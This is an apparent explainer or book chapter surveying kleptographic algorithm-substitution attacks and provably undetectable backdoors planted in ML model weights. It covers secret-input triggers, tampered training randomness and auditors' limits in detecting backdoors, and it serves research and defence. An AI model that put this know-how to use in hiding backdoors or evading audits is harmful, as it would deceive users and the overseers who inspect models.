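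Schemes that hide their random numbers are no safer. Bellare and colleagues describe an attack that works on any scheme with some randomness. The saboteur has a secret function, controlled by S, that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every possible ciphertext as if at random. For each message, E′ uses only random choices that produce a ciphertext whose assigned bit equals the next bit of the user's key. About half of the possible choices qualify. The saboteur can read off a 128-bit key after 128 messages, whatever those messages contain.

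The users see valid ciphertexts that look random, because without S they can't tell which half of the choices E′ is avoiding. This still holds if they know their own keys. E′ gets into difficulty only when none of the available choices gives the right bit. If the scheme uses just seven random bits, it has 2^7 = 128 choices, and the probability that all of them come out wrong is 2^-128. For a tester who sees q ciphertexts from a scheme with d possible choices, Bellare and colleagues prove that

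advantage ≤ q/2^d + ε

where ε measures how well anyone could tell the saboteur's keyed function from a truly random one. With d = 128 and a billion ciphertexts, the first term is about 2^-98. Real schemes typically use around 100 random bits rather than seven, which makes it far smaller still.

The proof covers only schemes in which different random choices give different ciphertexts, or are at least spread evenly across the ciphertexts. The attack must also count the messages it encrypts, so restarting the software could help expose it. Armour and Poettering report that Bellare, Jaeger and Kane removed both limitations in 2015 with an attack that works on every randomised scheme and keeps no count.

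### Only one valid ciphertext

A defender can remove the freedom to choose among ciphertexts that makes the leak possible. Bellare and colleagues say that a scheme has *unique ciphertexts* if, for any key, message and point in the conversation, the receiver's software accepts at most one ciphertext as an encryption of that message. They prove that any subversion of such a scheme that obeys the decryptability rule gives the saboteur exactly zero advantage in the surveillance game.

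E′ must produce a ciphertext that decrypts to the right message. Only one ciphertext does, and it is the one E would have produced. E′ therefore has to behave exactly like E, so the saboteur cannot tell them apart even with full knowledge of S.

Removing the random numbers isn't enough to get this property. Even if an honest sender always produces the same ciphertext for a message, the receiver's software might also accept others, which E′ could produce instead. Ordinary security doesn't help much either, because it protects against people who don't know the user's key, whereas E′ has the key and can use it in any way.

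In schemes with unique ciphertexts, the sender and receiver keep track of their position in the conversation, so that a repeated message such as "yes" encrypts differently each time. Bellare and colleagues show how to build these schemes from existing ones, including GCM, without losing efficiency. Shafi Goldwasser, later a co-author of the paper on undetectable backdoors in AI, and Silvio Micali had explained decades earlier why public-key encryption without randomness was dangerous. Bellare and colleagues think randomness can be dangerous too, because nobody can confirm from its output that software chose a number uniformly at random, even if a standard requires it to.

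The guarantee covers only what ciphertexts reveal. Subverted software could still leak the key by encoding it in tiny delays to its messages, or in other random numbers from the same protocol, such as those that a web server sends unencrypted at the start of a connection.

### The secret-input objection

In *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance* (2015), Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering found a more basic problem. The detection game lets a subversion count as undetectable even if testers have a negligible chance of catching it. The decryptability rule doesn't allow even a one in 2^128 chance of decryption failure, although a saboteur has no reason to care about a risk that small.

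If the rule allowed a negligible chance of failure, the saboteur could write an E′ that encrypts honestly unless the message equals a secret 128-bit value, in which case it attaches the user's key to the ciphertext. A tester who tries q messages finds the secret value with probability at most q/2^128, so the subversion is undetectable. The saboteur, who knows the value, can ask for its encryption and win the surveillance game almost every time. The same trick works against any practical scheme, with or without randomness and even if ciphertexts are unique, so this very slight change to the rule would leave no practical scheme that meets the definition.

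The secret value is a trigger, like the altered digits in Snoogle's loan applications. It could be a network address, a username or a location instead of a message, as long as the encryption software has access to it. The saboteur has to get the trigger to the victim's software, so this attack is better suited to spying on chosen targets than to reading everybody's traffic.

The theorem of Bellare and colleagues still holds, but the objection shows that it depends mostly on the decryptability rule, which excludes the kind of attack a careful saboteur would prefer. Users would be unlikely to notice the rare failure, because messages sometimes fail to decrypt for innocent reasons and most people would send them again.

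Random testing would work no better here than it did for Snoogle's bank. If a fraction f of all inputs are triggers, the probability that n random tests include at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

which is very nearly nf when nf is small. Suppose one input in 2^64 is a trigger. A billion random tests then find one with probability

10^9 / 2^64 ≈ 5.4 × 10^-11

or about 5 in 100 billion. To have an even chance, a tester would need about 1.3 × 10^19 tests, which would take about 400 years at a billion tests a second. The triggers in this example aren't even scarce in absolute terms. If the inputs are 128 bits long, there are 2^64 of them, or about 18 billion billion.

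If a billion random tests turn up no triggers, we can be 95% confident that no more than about three inputs in a billion are triggers. That would be reassuring about an accidental fault, which users would also meet at random. But a saboteur doesn't pick inputs at random, and the limit is about 55 billion times higher than the rate in the example.

### Watching for the leak itself

Degabriele and colleagues concluded that no one-time test could be enough and that users would have to keep checking. So they dropped the decryptability rule and changed what the detector must find. A detector that doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether someone has replaced the algorithm, but it may be able to tell when the replacement is leaking information.

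In their version, the saboteur first plays the surveillance game against a single user, choosing messages with full knowledge of S. The referee keeps a transcript of every message and the ciphertext it produced. The detector then gets the transcript and the user's key, and has to guess the same coin toss. The scheme passes if there is one detector for which, whatever the subversion and whatever the saboteur does,

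detector's advantage ≥ saboteur's advantage

The detector's chance of noticing the substitution is at least as good as the saboteur's chance of learning anything from it. A dormant trigger may go unnoticed indefinitely, but it leaks nothing until the saboteur uses it, and using it leaves evidence in the transcript.

The same detector has to work against every saboteur, so users don't need to guess what kind of attack to expect. The old definition had no such guarantee. A scheme met it as long as every useful subversion had *some* chance of causing a failure, even if that chance was 2^-128.

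Schemes with unique ciphertexts pass the new test as well. Each message in the transcript has only one correct ciphertext, so the detector can compute it and compare it with the one that was sent. This reveals any deviation, including one that happens only on a secret input. Randomised schemes don't allow this check, because a message can have more than one correct ciphertext.

This defence works only if the detector sees the user's key and all the traffic, and runs on software that the saboteur hasn't touched. Unless it checks each ciphertext before the machine sends it, the detector finds the leak only after the saboteur has received it. Like the earlier definition, this defence doesn't cover leaks outside the ciphertext, such as those through timing or power use.

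### The same problem as steganography

Steganography means hiding a message so that nobody suspects it exists. Simmons made it a subject of modern research with a story about two prisoners who want to plan an escape through letters that the warden reads. He got the idea from the missile problem, so researchers had long seen the resemblance between hidden messages and subverted algorithms.

In 2017, Berndt and Liśkiewicz proved in *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* that the two problems are essentially the same. They treat the ciphertexts of an encryption scheme as the prisoners' letters. A steganographic system is secure if no warden with feasible computing power can tell letters with hidden messages from ordinary ones, and reliable if the recipient can recover the hidden message. An undetectable and reliable substitution attack on a scheme exists if and only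 if a secure and reliable steganographic system exists for its ciphertexts, and the proof shows how to turn either one into the other.

This let them extend the attack from encryption to any cryptographic algorithm whose output is unpredictable enough to leak a secret undetectably. It also let them work out limits on how fast the secret can leak. An algorithm that uses ten random bits per ciphertext can't reliably hide more than ten bits in it. The limit is much lower for attacks that work without detailed knowledge of the target. They prove, in a standard idealised model, that such attacks can leak at most a constant times log κ bits per ciphertext, where κ is the length of the key. For a 128-bit key, log κ is 7. An attack that replaces an openly sent random number can leak a whole key at once only because it relies on a known feature of the scheme.

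Berndt and Liśkiewicz also prove that algorithms without randomness can't be subverted in this sense. This is consistent with the secret-input attack, which works on such algorithms, because their standard of success requires the saboteur to recover the secret whatever messages the user sends. An attack that waits for a trigger doesn't meet that requirement, though it may be all that a patient saboteur needs.

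### Subverted receivers and stolen keys

All these definitions assume that the saboteur tampers with the sender. Armour and Poettering also looked at the receiver, in schemes for message authentication. These schemes attach a short tag to each message, computed with a shared key, so the receiver can check that the message is genuine. A saboteur can replace the code that computes tags or the code that checks them. In either case the aim is to leak the key, which lets the saboteur forge a tag for any message, including a software update that could replace the encryption code too.

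Subversion attacks can work on HMAC, a very common scheme that uses no randomness. When a function has only one correct output for each input, subverted code can't leak anything through correct outputs. It has to give wrong outputs for some inputs, but rarely enough that nobody notices.

Yeh (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of kleptographic attacks, compares the tradition that began with Young and Yung in 1996 with the one that began with Bellare and colleagues in 2014. Young and Yung's device contains only a public key, while the main 2014 definitions put a secret key in the subverted code, where a reverse engineer could find and use it, though Bellare and colleagues note that a small change to the definitions allows a public key instead. Yeh also proposes a general definition that covers a saboteur's various possible goals, and classifies earlier attacks as strong or weak according to their structure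 and how undetectable they are.

Researchers are also applying these ideas to new standards. *Kleptographic Attacks Against Implicit Rejection* (2025) examines how a saboteur could exploit the way Kyber, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, handles ciphertexts that fail to decrypt. Cryptographers had mostly debated that design choice on grounds other than sabotage.

*(Im)Possibility of Symmetric Encryption against Coordinated Algorithm Substitution Attacks and Key Exfiltration* (Colombo and Vizár, 2025) considers a saboteur who replaces the algorithm and also steals keys from the victim's machine, as spyware can. Earlier work had found defences against each attack separately. For example, one defence against theft is a key so large that it is hard to smuggle out. Colombo and Vizár prove that no symmetric scheme can by itself withstand both attacks combined, and they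 describe a realistic attack that shows why.

Their solution is a scheme that brings back randomness but takes it from a source outside the suspect machine. They prove that the scheme resists the combined attack as long as users can verify that source. Bellare and colleagues had objected to randomness that nobody could check, and a verifiable source answers that objection. However, users have to find a source of random numbers that the saboteur doesn't control.

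## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors in model weights?

Training a model, like encrypting a message, uses random numbers that the user rarely sees and can't easily check. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a saboteur who controls only those numbers can give some simple networks a backdoor that no feasible inspection of the weights will reveal. They also proved that any kind of classifier can be given a backdoor that is undetectable to auditors who can't read the weights. Later papers have moved towards larger and more ordinary networks, but they usually rely on a stronger assumption or prove a weaker guarantee.

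### What counts as a backdoor

Suppose an honest training procedure, called Train, takes labelled examples and returns a classifier h that answers +1 or −1, for "approve" or "refuse". The saboteur has two algorithms of their own. Backdoor is also a training procedure, but it returns a secret key along with its classifier h̃. Activate takes the key and any input x, and returns an altered input x′ such that

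‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

Here γ is the largest change the saboteur can make, so a small change flips the classifier's answer. Snoogle would run Backdoor once to build the bank's loan classifier, and run Activate each time a customer paid for a cleaned profile.

The auditor receives one classifier and has to say whether it came from Train or Backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if no feasible test beats guessing by more than a negligible amount. Goldwasser and colleagues call it black-box or white-box undetectable, depending on the auditor's access.

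A backdoor is therefore undetectable only relative to a particular choice of the training algorithm Train, which determines what an honest model looks like. A convenient Train makes undetectability easier to prove, and some later papers choose one.

The definition also implies that a backdoored model can't be noticeably less accurate than an honest one, because auditors could detect the difference by measuring accuracy on fresh examples. Inputs that trigger the backdoor by accident must therefore be extremely rare.

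A separate property, non-replicability, protects the saboteur's monopoly on using the backdoor. Snoogle's customers can compare their original applications with the cleaned ones. If they could learn from a few such pairs how to clean anyone's application, they could compete with Snoogle. Goldwasser and colleagues define the property by comparing two outsiders who both have the full description of the model. One of them can also request altered versions of as many inputs as they like. The backdoor is non-replicable if this extra help raises their chance of producing a new working alteration by only a negligible amount.

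The definition has to be a comparison because most classifiers already have adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make the model misclassify them. Outsiders can often find these without a backdoor, so a definition that required outsiders to find none would rule out most models.

### Any classifier, if the auditor can't look inside

The more general of the 2022 theorems assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and almost all of cryptography depends on them. If they exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that is non-replicable and black-box undetectable.

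This is the result behind Snoogle's signed applications. The backdoored classifier differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid digital signature, so finding an input on which the two disagree requires forging a signature, even for someone who can read all the weights. They may well notice that the network contains a signature checker, which is good evidence of sabotage, but they still can't trigger the backdoor or show anyone an example of it working. The engineer who opens Young and Yung's device is similarly limited, because they find only the saboteur's public key.

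This theorem gives a saboteur of open-weight models much less protection than it gives a company that keeps its weights private. Auditors who can read the weights still might not find the checker. Goldwasser and colleagues think some versions might be hard to recognise among the other weights, but they couldn't prove it.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) applies the result to image classifiers and suggests some honest uses for such backdoors. A company could put one in its own model as a watermark. If a rival's service later ran a stolen copy, the company could prove it by making the copy respond to a signed image. The proofs for these uses also assume that the other side can only query the model.

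### Honest data, honest training and dishonest randomness

The white-box theorem applies to a much narrower class of models, those trained with Random Fourier Features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. These models are networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers from a normal distribution (the bell curve). Training adjusts only the weights of the output layer, which combine the hidden layer's results into a classification.

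Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if certain lattice problems are hard, this method has a backdoor that is white-box undetectable. The saboteur uses the client's data and follows the client's training procedure exactly, tampering only with the random numbers. An auditor can't detect the backdoor even with access to every weight, all the training data and those random numbers.

The saboteur can trigger the backdoor on any input by changing a small number of its coordinates. If the input has d coordinates, about d^ε of them need to change, where ε can be any fixed number above zero. With a million coordinates and ε = 1/4, that is about 32.

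A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions, and lattice problems involve finding, roughly, how short a step can take you from one grid point to another. Cryptographers already use the difficulty of such problems in encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Lattice problems are connected to backdoors through a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which is to tell a completely random cloud of points from one with a faint, regular pattern along a secret direction. In 2021 Bruna and three colleagues proved that an efficient method for solving CLWE would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for the lattice problems, including their hardest cases.

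If an auditor could recognise the backdoored networks, anyone could use that auditor to solve CLWE. They would take a batch of random numbers of unknown origin, use them to train a network honestly, and learn from the auditor's verdict whether the numbers contained a hidden pattern. This works because the saboteur trains honestly after choosing the random numbers, so anyone can carry out the training without knowing the secret. Tampering only with the random numbers makes the sabotage easier to analyse but also harder to prevent, since a client who verified the data and every step of the training, but not the source of the random numbers, would still receive the backdoor.

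Goldwasser and colleagues also gave a white-box result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The first layer is again random and stays fixed. This result instead assumes that sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) is hard. The task in sparse PCA is to detect that a random cloud of points is slightly stretched along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

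The evidence for this assumption comes from the planted clique problem. If a coin toss decides whether each pair among a million people know each other, the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else will have only a few dozen members. If someone then introduces 500 of these people to one another, they form a group far too large to have arisen by chance. An unlimited search would find it, but nobody knows a feasible method that reliably does so when the group is much smaller than the square root of the population, here 1,000. The ReLU guarantee is also somewhat weaker in form. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the auditor's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but too slowly to count as negligible in the cryptographic sense.

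These results have two serious limits. First, most modern networks also start from random weights, but training then changes all their layers, and the theorems don't cover what that would do to a hidden pattern. Second, the white-box backdoor is very easy to replicate. Anyone who sees one input before and after alteration can work out the key, so Snoogle's first customer could start selling the same service. A saboteur who wanted a NOBUS weakness would have exclusive use of it only until somebody recorded its use.

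*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026), whose first author works at an NSA laboratory, implements the theorem's backdoor. Its statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models, but the paper does not try to reproduce the proof that detection is hard.

The theorems also affect research on training classifiers that have no adversarial examples and certifying that they have none. Suppose a training method always produces such classifiers. If that method has an undetectable backdoor, there is another classifier that looks exactly like one the method produced, but in which every input has an adversarial example. No feasible inspection can then certify that a classifier from an untrusted source is robust, even if its maker claims to have used that method.

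### How it compares with a subverted cipher

The definitions have the same structure as those for algorithm-substitution attacks. In both cases, the saboteur exploits the fact that more than one result would be acceptable.

| | Algorithm-substitution attack | Backdoor in model weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the saboteur replaces | An honest cryptographic algorithm | Honest training, or just its random numbers |
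| Where the saboteur's freedom lies | Many ciphertexts are valid for the same message | Many sets of weights are plausible results of the same training |
| What the saboteur gains | The user's secret key | Control over the model's answers |
| Who tests | A watchdog that studies outputs and knows the user's keys | An auditor who queries the model and, with white-box access, reads its weights |

The main difference is that a subverted cipher leaks secrets, while a backdoored model behaves as the saboteur wants. The saboteur can exploit the cipher just by intercepting ciphertexts, each of which may carry part of the key, but to exploit the model, they or an accomplice must get an altered input to it. The closest match in cryptography is therefore the attack that Degabriele and colleagues described, in which a secret input triggers the subverted software.

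The difference matters for defence because a watchdog can check a scheme with unique ciphertexts against the one correct output, while the bank has no known correct answers to compare with its classifier's decisions. It bought the classifier because it didn't know the right answer for each application, and even a classifier without a backdoor would get some of them wrong.

The white-box theorem is also stronger in one way than most of its counterparts in cryptography, because an auditor who inspects the backdoored network's weights sees nothing wrong. An engineer who opens Young and Yung's device, by contrast, can at least see that somebody has tampered with it.

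### What the key is worth

A backdoor is useful to its owner only if it lets them do something that other people can't. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) proposed a measure of this advantage, called backdoor strength. It compares what the key holder can achieve with what the best feasible attacker can achieve using the model alone. A strength above 1 means the key gives its holder extra power.

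By this measure, the 2022 backdoor for Random Fourier Features has a strength below 1, because someone without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides. Bogdanov and colleagues credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

These classifiers seem to be much easier to fool with natural adversarial examples than the 2022 paper suggests. The paper says that such examples need alterations of about √d, far larger than the saboteur's d^ε. But the √d comes from a general geometric result, which shows only that a typical input lies within roughly that distance of a point where the classifier's output changes. Particular classifiers can be fooled by much smaller alterations.

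The undetectability theorem is still correct. The saboteur can plant a pattern that nobody can feasibly find, but it is of little use in a network that anyone can already fool. Goldwasser and colleagues had not analysed what outsiders could do without the key in this case.

### Undetectable with unlimited computing

Bogdanov and colleagues also proved that their backdoors for networks with any number of layers are statistically undetectable, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power can't reliably find them. This is the strongest kind of undetectability proved so far.

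They measure how alike the honest and sabotaged models are with the total variation distance. For two distributions P and Q, this is

d(P, Q) = ½ × the sum over all x of |P(x) − Q(x)|

(For weights, which can take any value in a continuous range, an integral replaces the sum.) The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same result. Suppose an auditor receives one model, which is equally likely to be honest or sabotaged. The best possible auditor guesses right with probability

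½ + d/2

At a distance of 0.01, that is 50.5%. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time is at the same distance from a fair one, and you learn almost nothing from a single toss about which of the two you have. You could eventually find out by tossing it many times, and an auditor could likewise learn more from a saboteur who released many separately trained models.

The theorem covers feedforward networks, in which information passes through the layers in one direction, that meet three constraints:

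- The first layer is a random matrix that turns n input numbers into a smaller number m, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances, so they can't pull nearby points far apart or squeeze distant points together.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

For every feasible training procedure of this kind, Bogdanov and colleagues proved that there is a backdoored version in which, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

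distance ≤ √(m/n)

strength ≥ 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm))

where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. As in 2022, the saboteur tampers only with the randomness of the first layer. Undetectability needs no assumption about hard problems. The bound on strength does need one, again about lattices, because an outsider with unlimited computing power could find whatever the key holder knows.

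With the 2022 backdoors, a small change to an input has a large effect on the answer. This one instead lets the saboteur change an input in a way that ought to matter but has almost no effect. The original and changed inputs form a "collision", a pair of different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical, and the key holder can produce a partner for any input. This backdoor would be much less useful than Snoogle's for getting loans approved, but Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that someone could use such pairs to cause false matches or missed detections in sensitive systems.

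Every honestly trained network of this type also contains collisions, but nobody can feasibly find them. The saboteur knows where one is, just as the designer of Dual EC could know a number d that exists for any pair of points. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find a collision, but it would give no evidence of whether anyone had planted it.

Bogdanov and colleagues were surprised to find cryptographic properties in such a natural component of machine learning. Random matrices like the one in the first layer are a standard way to compress data while keeping similar items close together, but cryptographic systems usually need careful design, and a small change can ruin them.

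The constraints are severe, though. The rule against squeezing points together excludes ordinary classifiers, because they reduce their results to a handful of labels at the end. For their demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues instead built a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of 256 numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists. In their example, the list for a doctored picture of an ankle boot was much closer to the original picture's list than the list for another ankle boot was.

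The formula also gives a small distance only when the compression is extreme. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a distance of 0.01 requires n to be 10,000 times m. The demonstration compressed 784 pixels into 256 numbers, for which √(m/n) is about 0.57. That bound would allow an auditor to be right almost 80% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the actual distance for future work. They also prove that their bound is nearly the best possible for this backdoor, because a simple, fast test has an advantage of about √(m/n). The auditor's advantage is therefore small when the compression is extreme, but never negligible in the cryptographic sense. The guarantee is weaker in that one respect than the 2022 result for Random Fourier Features.

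In separate tests on a single layer, with n = 100 and m between 10 and 30, the planted collisions were hundreds of millions of times closer than the best that three search methods found without the key. But the backdoors in these tests were too strong for the statistical guarantee to apply. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that these backdoors are still computationally undetectable, and leave the question open.

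Like Ngo and colleagues, they see an honest use for their result. A developer could plant a collision and later reveal it to prove who trained the model. This works only once, because revealing the collision gives the secret away. The researchers expect that the developer could avoid this problem with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that someone knows a secret without disclosing it.

### Scrambled models and language models

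Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, proved that it can be both, for any training method, if honest developers scramble their models before release.

Kalavasis and colleagues use indistinguishability obfuscation for the scrambling. It rewrites a program without changing what the program does, and nobody can feasibly tell which of two equally large programs with identical behaviour the result came from. The theorem assumes that such obfuscation is possible and that one-way functions exist. They argue that a company might have good reasons to obfuscate its models, since weights can reveal trade secrets and parts of the training data.

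The 2024 theorem depends heavily on the choice of Train, which produces honest models that are obfuscated too. The auditor therefore doesn't compare the suspect model with a naturally trained network. Goldwasser and colleagues had considered obfuscation and concluded that its guarantees were too weak to hide a backdoor in such a network. Bogdanov and colleagues object that obfuscating the honest models makes them contrived, and that obfuscation is still far too inefficient for practical use. It is especially ill-suited to open-weight models, since people download them largely to study and modify them. Someone who received an obfuscated model could refuse it.

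Kalavasis and colleagues extend their method to language models. The saboteur can hide information in the last digits of a number without anyone noticing, but text has no last digits. The result for language models therefore also assumes a steganographic function, which hides information in ordinary-looking text.

Andis Draguns and three colleagues took a different approach to language models in 2024. According to Eggen and colleagues, no feasible search can find an input that triggers their backdoor, even with access to the weights. But the backdoor itself isn't white-box undetectable, so an auditor might see that the network contains something odd and still be unable to make it misbehave. Neither result settles what auditors can do about language models poisoned through their training data.

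### Image classifiers that people actually use

Two papers from May 2026 study standard image classifiers, including ResNets and Vision Transformers, in which every layer has been trained in the ordinary way. Nobody knows how to describe the distribution of weights that this training produces, so there is no obvious honest distribution for a proof to use.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, define a set of clean models to compare the backdoored model with. The set contains every version of a clean, already trained classifier that can be made by adding a little random noise to certain weights. If the original classifier's decisions aren't too close, the noise doesn't change any of them, so the noisy versions are as clean as the original. They prove that telling the backdoored model from these noisy versions is at least as hard as sparse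 PCA, even for an auditor who can read all the weights.

Eggen and colleagues object that training does not naturally produce noisy weights of this kind. Choudhary and colleagues argue in defence that a sound detector must never reject a clean model, and that the noisy models are clean. Both points seem right to me, but they answer different questions.

The theorem rules out a detector that accepts every working classifier and still catches the backdoor. It doesn't rule out a stricter auditor who rejects any model with noticeable, unexplained noise in its weights, even if that sometimes means rejecting a harmless one.

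Choudhary and colleagues tested their backdoor on three types of network and three sets of images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it succeeded on at least 93% of altered images with every network. Three published detection tools did little better than chance, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where guessing scores 0. But the backdoored classifiers were between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals. A loss near the top of that range would warn anyone who knew how accurate the model should be. The theorem describes what happens as networks grow very large, so it doesn't rule out such clues in networks of ordinary size.

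Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial reference distribution, but they don't prove that their backdoor is undetectable. The 2022 theorems need the secret direction to be random, whereas Eggen and colleagues use one that the network has already learned for telling two classes of image apart, so a capable auditor could estimate it. They conjecture that the auditor still couldn't tell whether anyone had strengthened that direction, because trained weights naturally contain many similar patterns. They limit the conjecture to auditors who can't train clean models of their own for comparison.

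Their experiments also show that how much a backdoor adds to an attack can vary widely. They tested the same altered images on backdoored and clean networks. In one test, the images were altered to make a Vision Transformer mistake one type of white blood cell (a basophil) for another (an eosinophil). This worked 89% of the time on the backdoored network and almost never on the clean one. In another test, with images of tissue samples, the alteration worked every time on the backdoored network but also 96% of the time on the clean one, so the saboteur gained almost nothing by tampering with the weights.

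## What can an auditor detect in principle?

An auditor needs something to compare a suspect system with. For a cipher, that is the published specification, which defines the correct output for every input or, if the algorithm uses random numbers, the probability of each output. Nobody can write such a specification for a model's weights, so model auditors must rely on weaker comparisons.

### A watchdog with a specification

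Cryptographers classify watchdogs, the testers that compare a product with its specification, by what they can access. An offline watchdog tests the product once, before anyone uses it. An online watchdog also reads the messages that users later exchange. An omniscient watchdog, such as the detector that Degabriele and colleagues proposed, also has the users' secret keys.

Even an offline watchdog, which tests a product only before people use it, can give a useful guarantee. It draws test inputs from the same distribution as users' inputs, computes the correct answers from the specification, and compares them with the product's answers. If the product is wrong on one in a thousand of these inputs, 10,000 tests have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing the fault. But to catch an error on a single secret input, a watchdog must still be checking the product's answers when someone uses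 that input.

Products that use random numbers are harder to check. One remedy is to split the program into a part that produces random numbers and a part that only computes with them. The computing part has a single correct output for each input, so the watchdog can test it against the specification.

AI training also seems to split into random numbers and a fixed computation on the data, but people who download a model rarely have the data or the random numbers. Without them, they would need to know what honestly trained weights look like in general, and Eggen and colleagues note that nobody can yet describe that mathematically. For simple networks like those in the 2022 proofs, however, the auditor does have a precise description of what an innocent model would look like, which Choudhary and colleagues call a "natural null hypothesis".

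### What an auditor can use instead

The best substitute for a specification is a clean copy of the same model. If the developer publishes a fingerprint of the original weights, a user can quickly check that a download matches it. This check would have caught the altered model that Mithril Security uploaded, but it can't detect anything that went wrong before the developer took the fingerprint.

Auditors more often have a related model. Many published models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model, meaning the base was trained further on a smaller set of examples. The auditor can then ask what the fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares several methods that translate the main differences between the two models into ranked lists of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, a good method should put "whale" at the top. The paper's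 score is meant for ranking the methods and can't establish that a model is clean. If the base model already has the backdoor, it won't show up as a difference between the two models.

The size of a change in a model's weights is also hard to interpret. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents, notes that fine-tuning always moves the weights, so movement alone isn't evidence of a backdoor. It compares each poisoned model with a benign one, fine-tuned by the same recipe on the same data without the poisoned half. The poisoned models had moved further from the base model at both sizes tested. Only an auditor who knows the recipe can make this comparison.

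An auditor with a great deal of money could train the whole model a second time. However, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that a rerun with the same data, code and random numbers does not produce the same weights. In a short test of three such runs of a model with a billion weights, the weights began to differ at the first step. Two runs on the same machine ended up almost as far apart as runs on different machines. Such differences usually arise because parallel processors add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding.

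The final weights of a full-length rerun had a cosine of 0.110 with the original's, where 1 means the two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. For runs with different random numbers, the cosine was 0.0004. The rerun was therefore recognisably related to the original but far from a copy, so a mismatch between the weights is not evidence of sabotage.

The auditor could instead compare how the models behave. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how closely language models that differ only in their random seed agree about the next word. The models' predictions converge early in training, then diverge sharply, and slowly converge again if the models are large enough. The models agree more on common words than on rare ones. This is a problem for the auditor, because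 triggers are rare by design and honest models may well disagree most on unusual text.

Honest training runs can also go wrong. *PolyPythias* (2025) examined 50 training runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes. Training usually followed a very consistent course, but a few runs were clear outliers. An auditor who treated every outlier as sabotage would accuse some honest developers.

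Someone with neither a clean copy nor a second run must rely on a general idea of what honest training produces. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved a limit on how far this can go when the saboteur poisons the training data. They considered a universal detector, one that has to work against every attacker without knowing anything about the attack. They gave it generous help, including the entire training set and an exact description of how clean examples are distributed. To have an error rate of at most α, it still needs a training set of at least roughly

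√(β|X| × log(1/2α))

examples, where |X| is the number of possible examples and β is how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap.

The square root arises for the same reason as in the birthday problem. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over a vast number of possibilities, and poisoned ones come from a secret subset. Each poisoned example looks normal, so the only clue is that examples drawn from a smaller set start repeating sooner. Repeats start to appear when the number of examples is about the square root of the set's size. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, |X| is 256^784, so with any realistic overlap, detection would need a training set of more than 2^3,000 images. If the number of possible examples is infinite, every universal detector does no better than guessing against some attacker.

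Detection can still work, as Pichler and colleagues stress, but a detector has to assume something about the attack, whether or not the detector's designers admit this. The theorem is also somewhat harsh on detectors, because it counts a large enough change in the training data as a backdoor even if the trained model behaves no differently. Pichler and colleagues also make the more practical complaint that researchers usually test their detectors only on backdoored models and don't report how often they flag clean ones.

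### Four different tasks

Claims that backdoors can or can't be "detected" often concern different tasks. An auditor may want to decide whether a model has a backdoor, find one trigger, reconstruct the rule that determines which inputs are triggers, or remove the unwanted behaviour. Success at one task doesn't generally guarantee success at another, although if the trigger is a fixed phrase, finding it also reveals the rule.

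The two main constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues show that one auditing task can be feasible when another isn't. An auditor who reads the weights may recognise the signature backdoor but can't feasibly find a trigger for it. An auditor can't feasibly recognise the backdoor for Random Fourier Features, but can easily reconstruct it given one altered input and its original.

Removal may require none of the other three, as Or Zamir illustrated by comparing it to hand sanitizer. Conversely, an auditor who has reconstructed the rule can block triggers before they reach the model, but the model still contains the backdoor.

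### To install a rule is to learn it

Kaneko's theorem, from October 2026, concerns reconstruction. It applies to a saboteur who works by poisoning, and has five premises:

1. The saboteur has a rule V that classifies every input as a trigger or not. V affects training only through the labels on the examples. The starting weights and all other random choices are independent of it.
2. The training examples come from the same distribution of inputs on which the backdoor later has to work.
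3. The backdoor works. The model gives the saboteur's chosen output on nearly all triggers and on hardly any other inputs, and anyone who runs the model can tell whether it has done so.
4. The training procedure is public, apart from V. (Cryptographers make the same assumption about ciphers, where only the key is secret.)
5. The defender has at least as many labelled examples as the saboteur used, from the same distribution.

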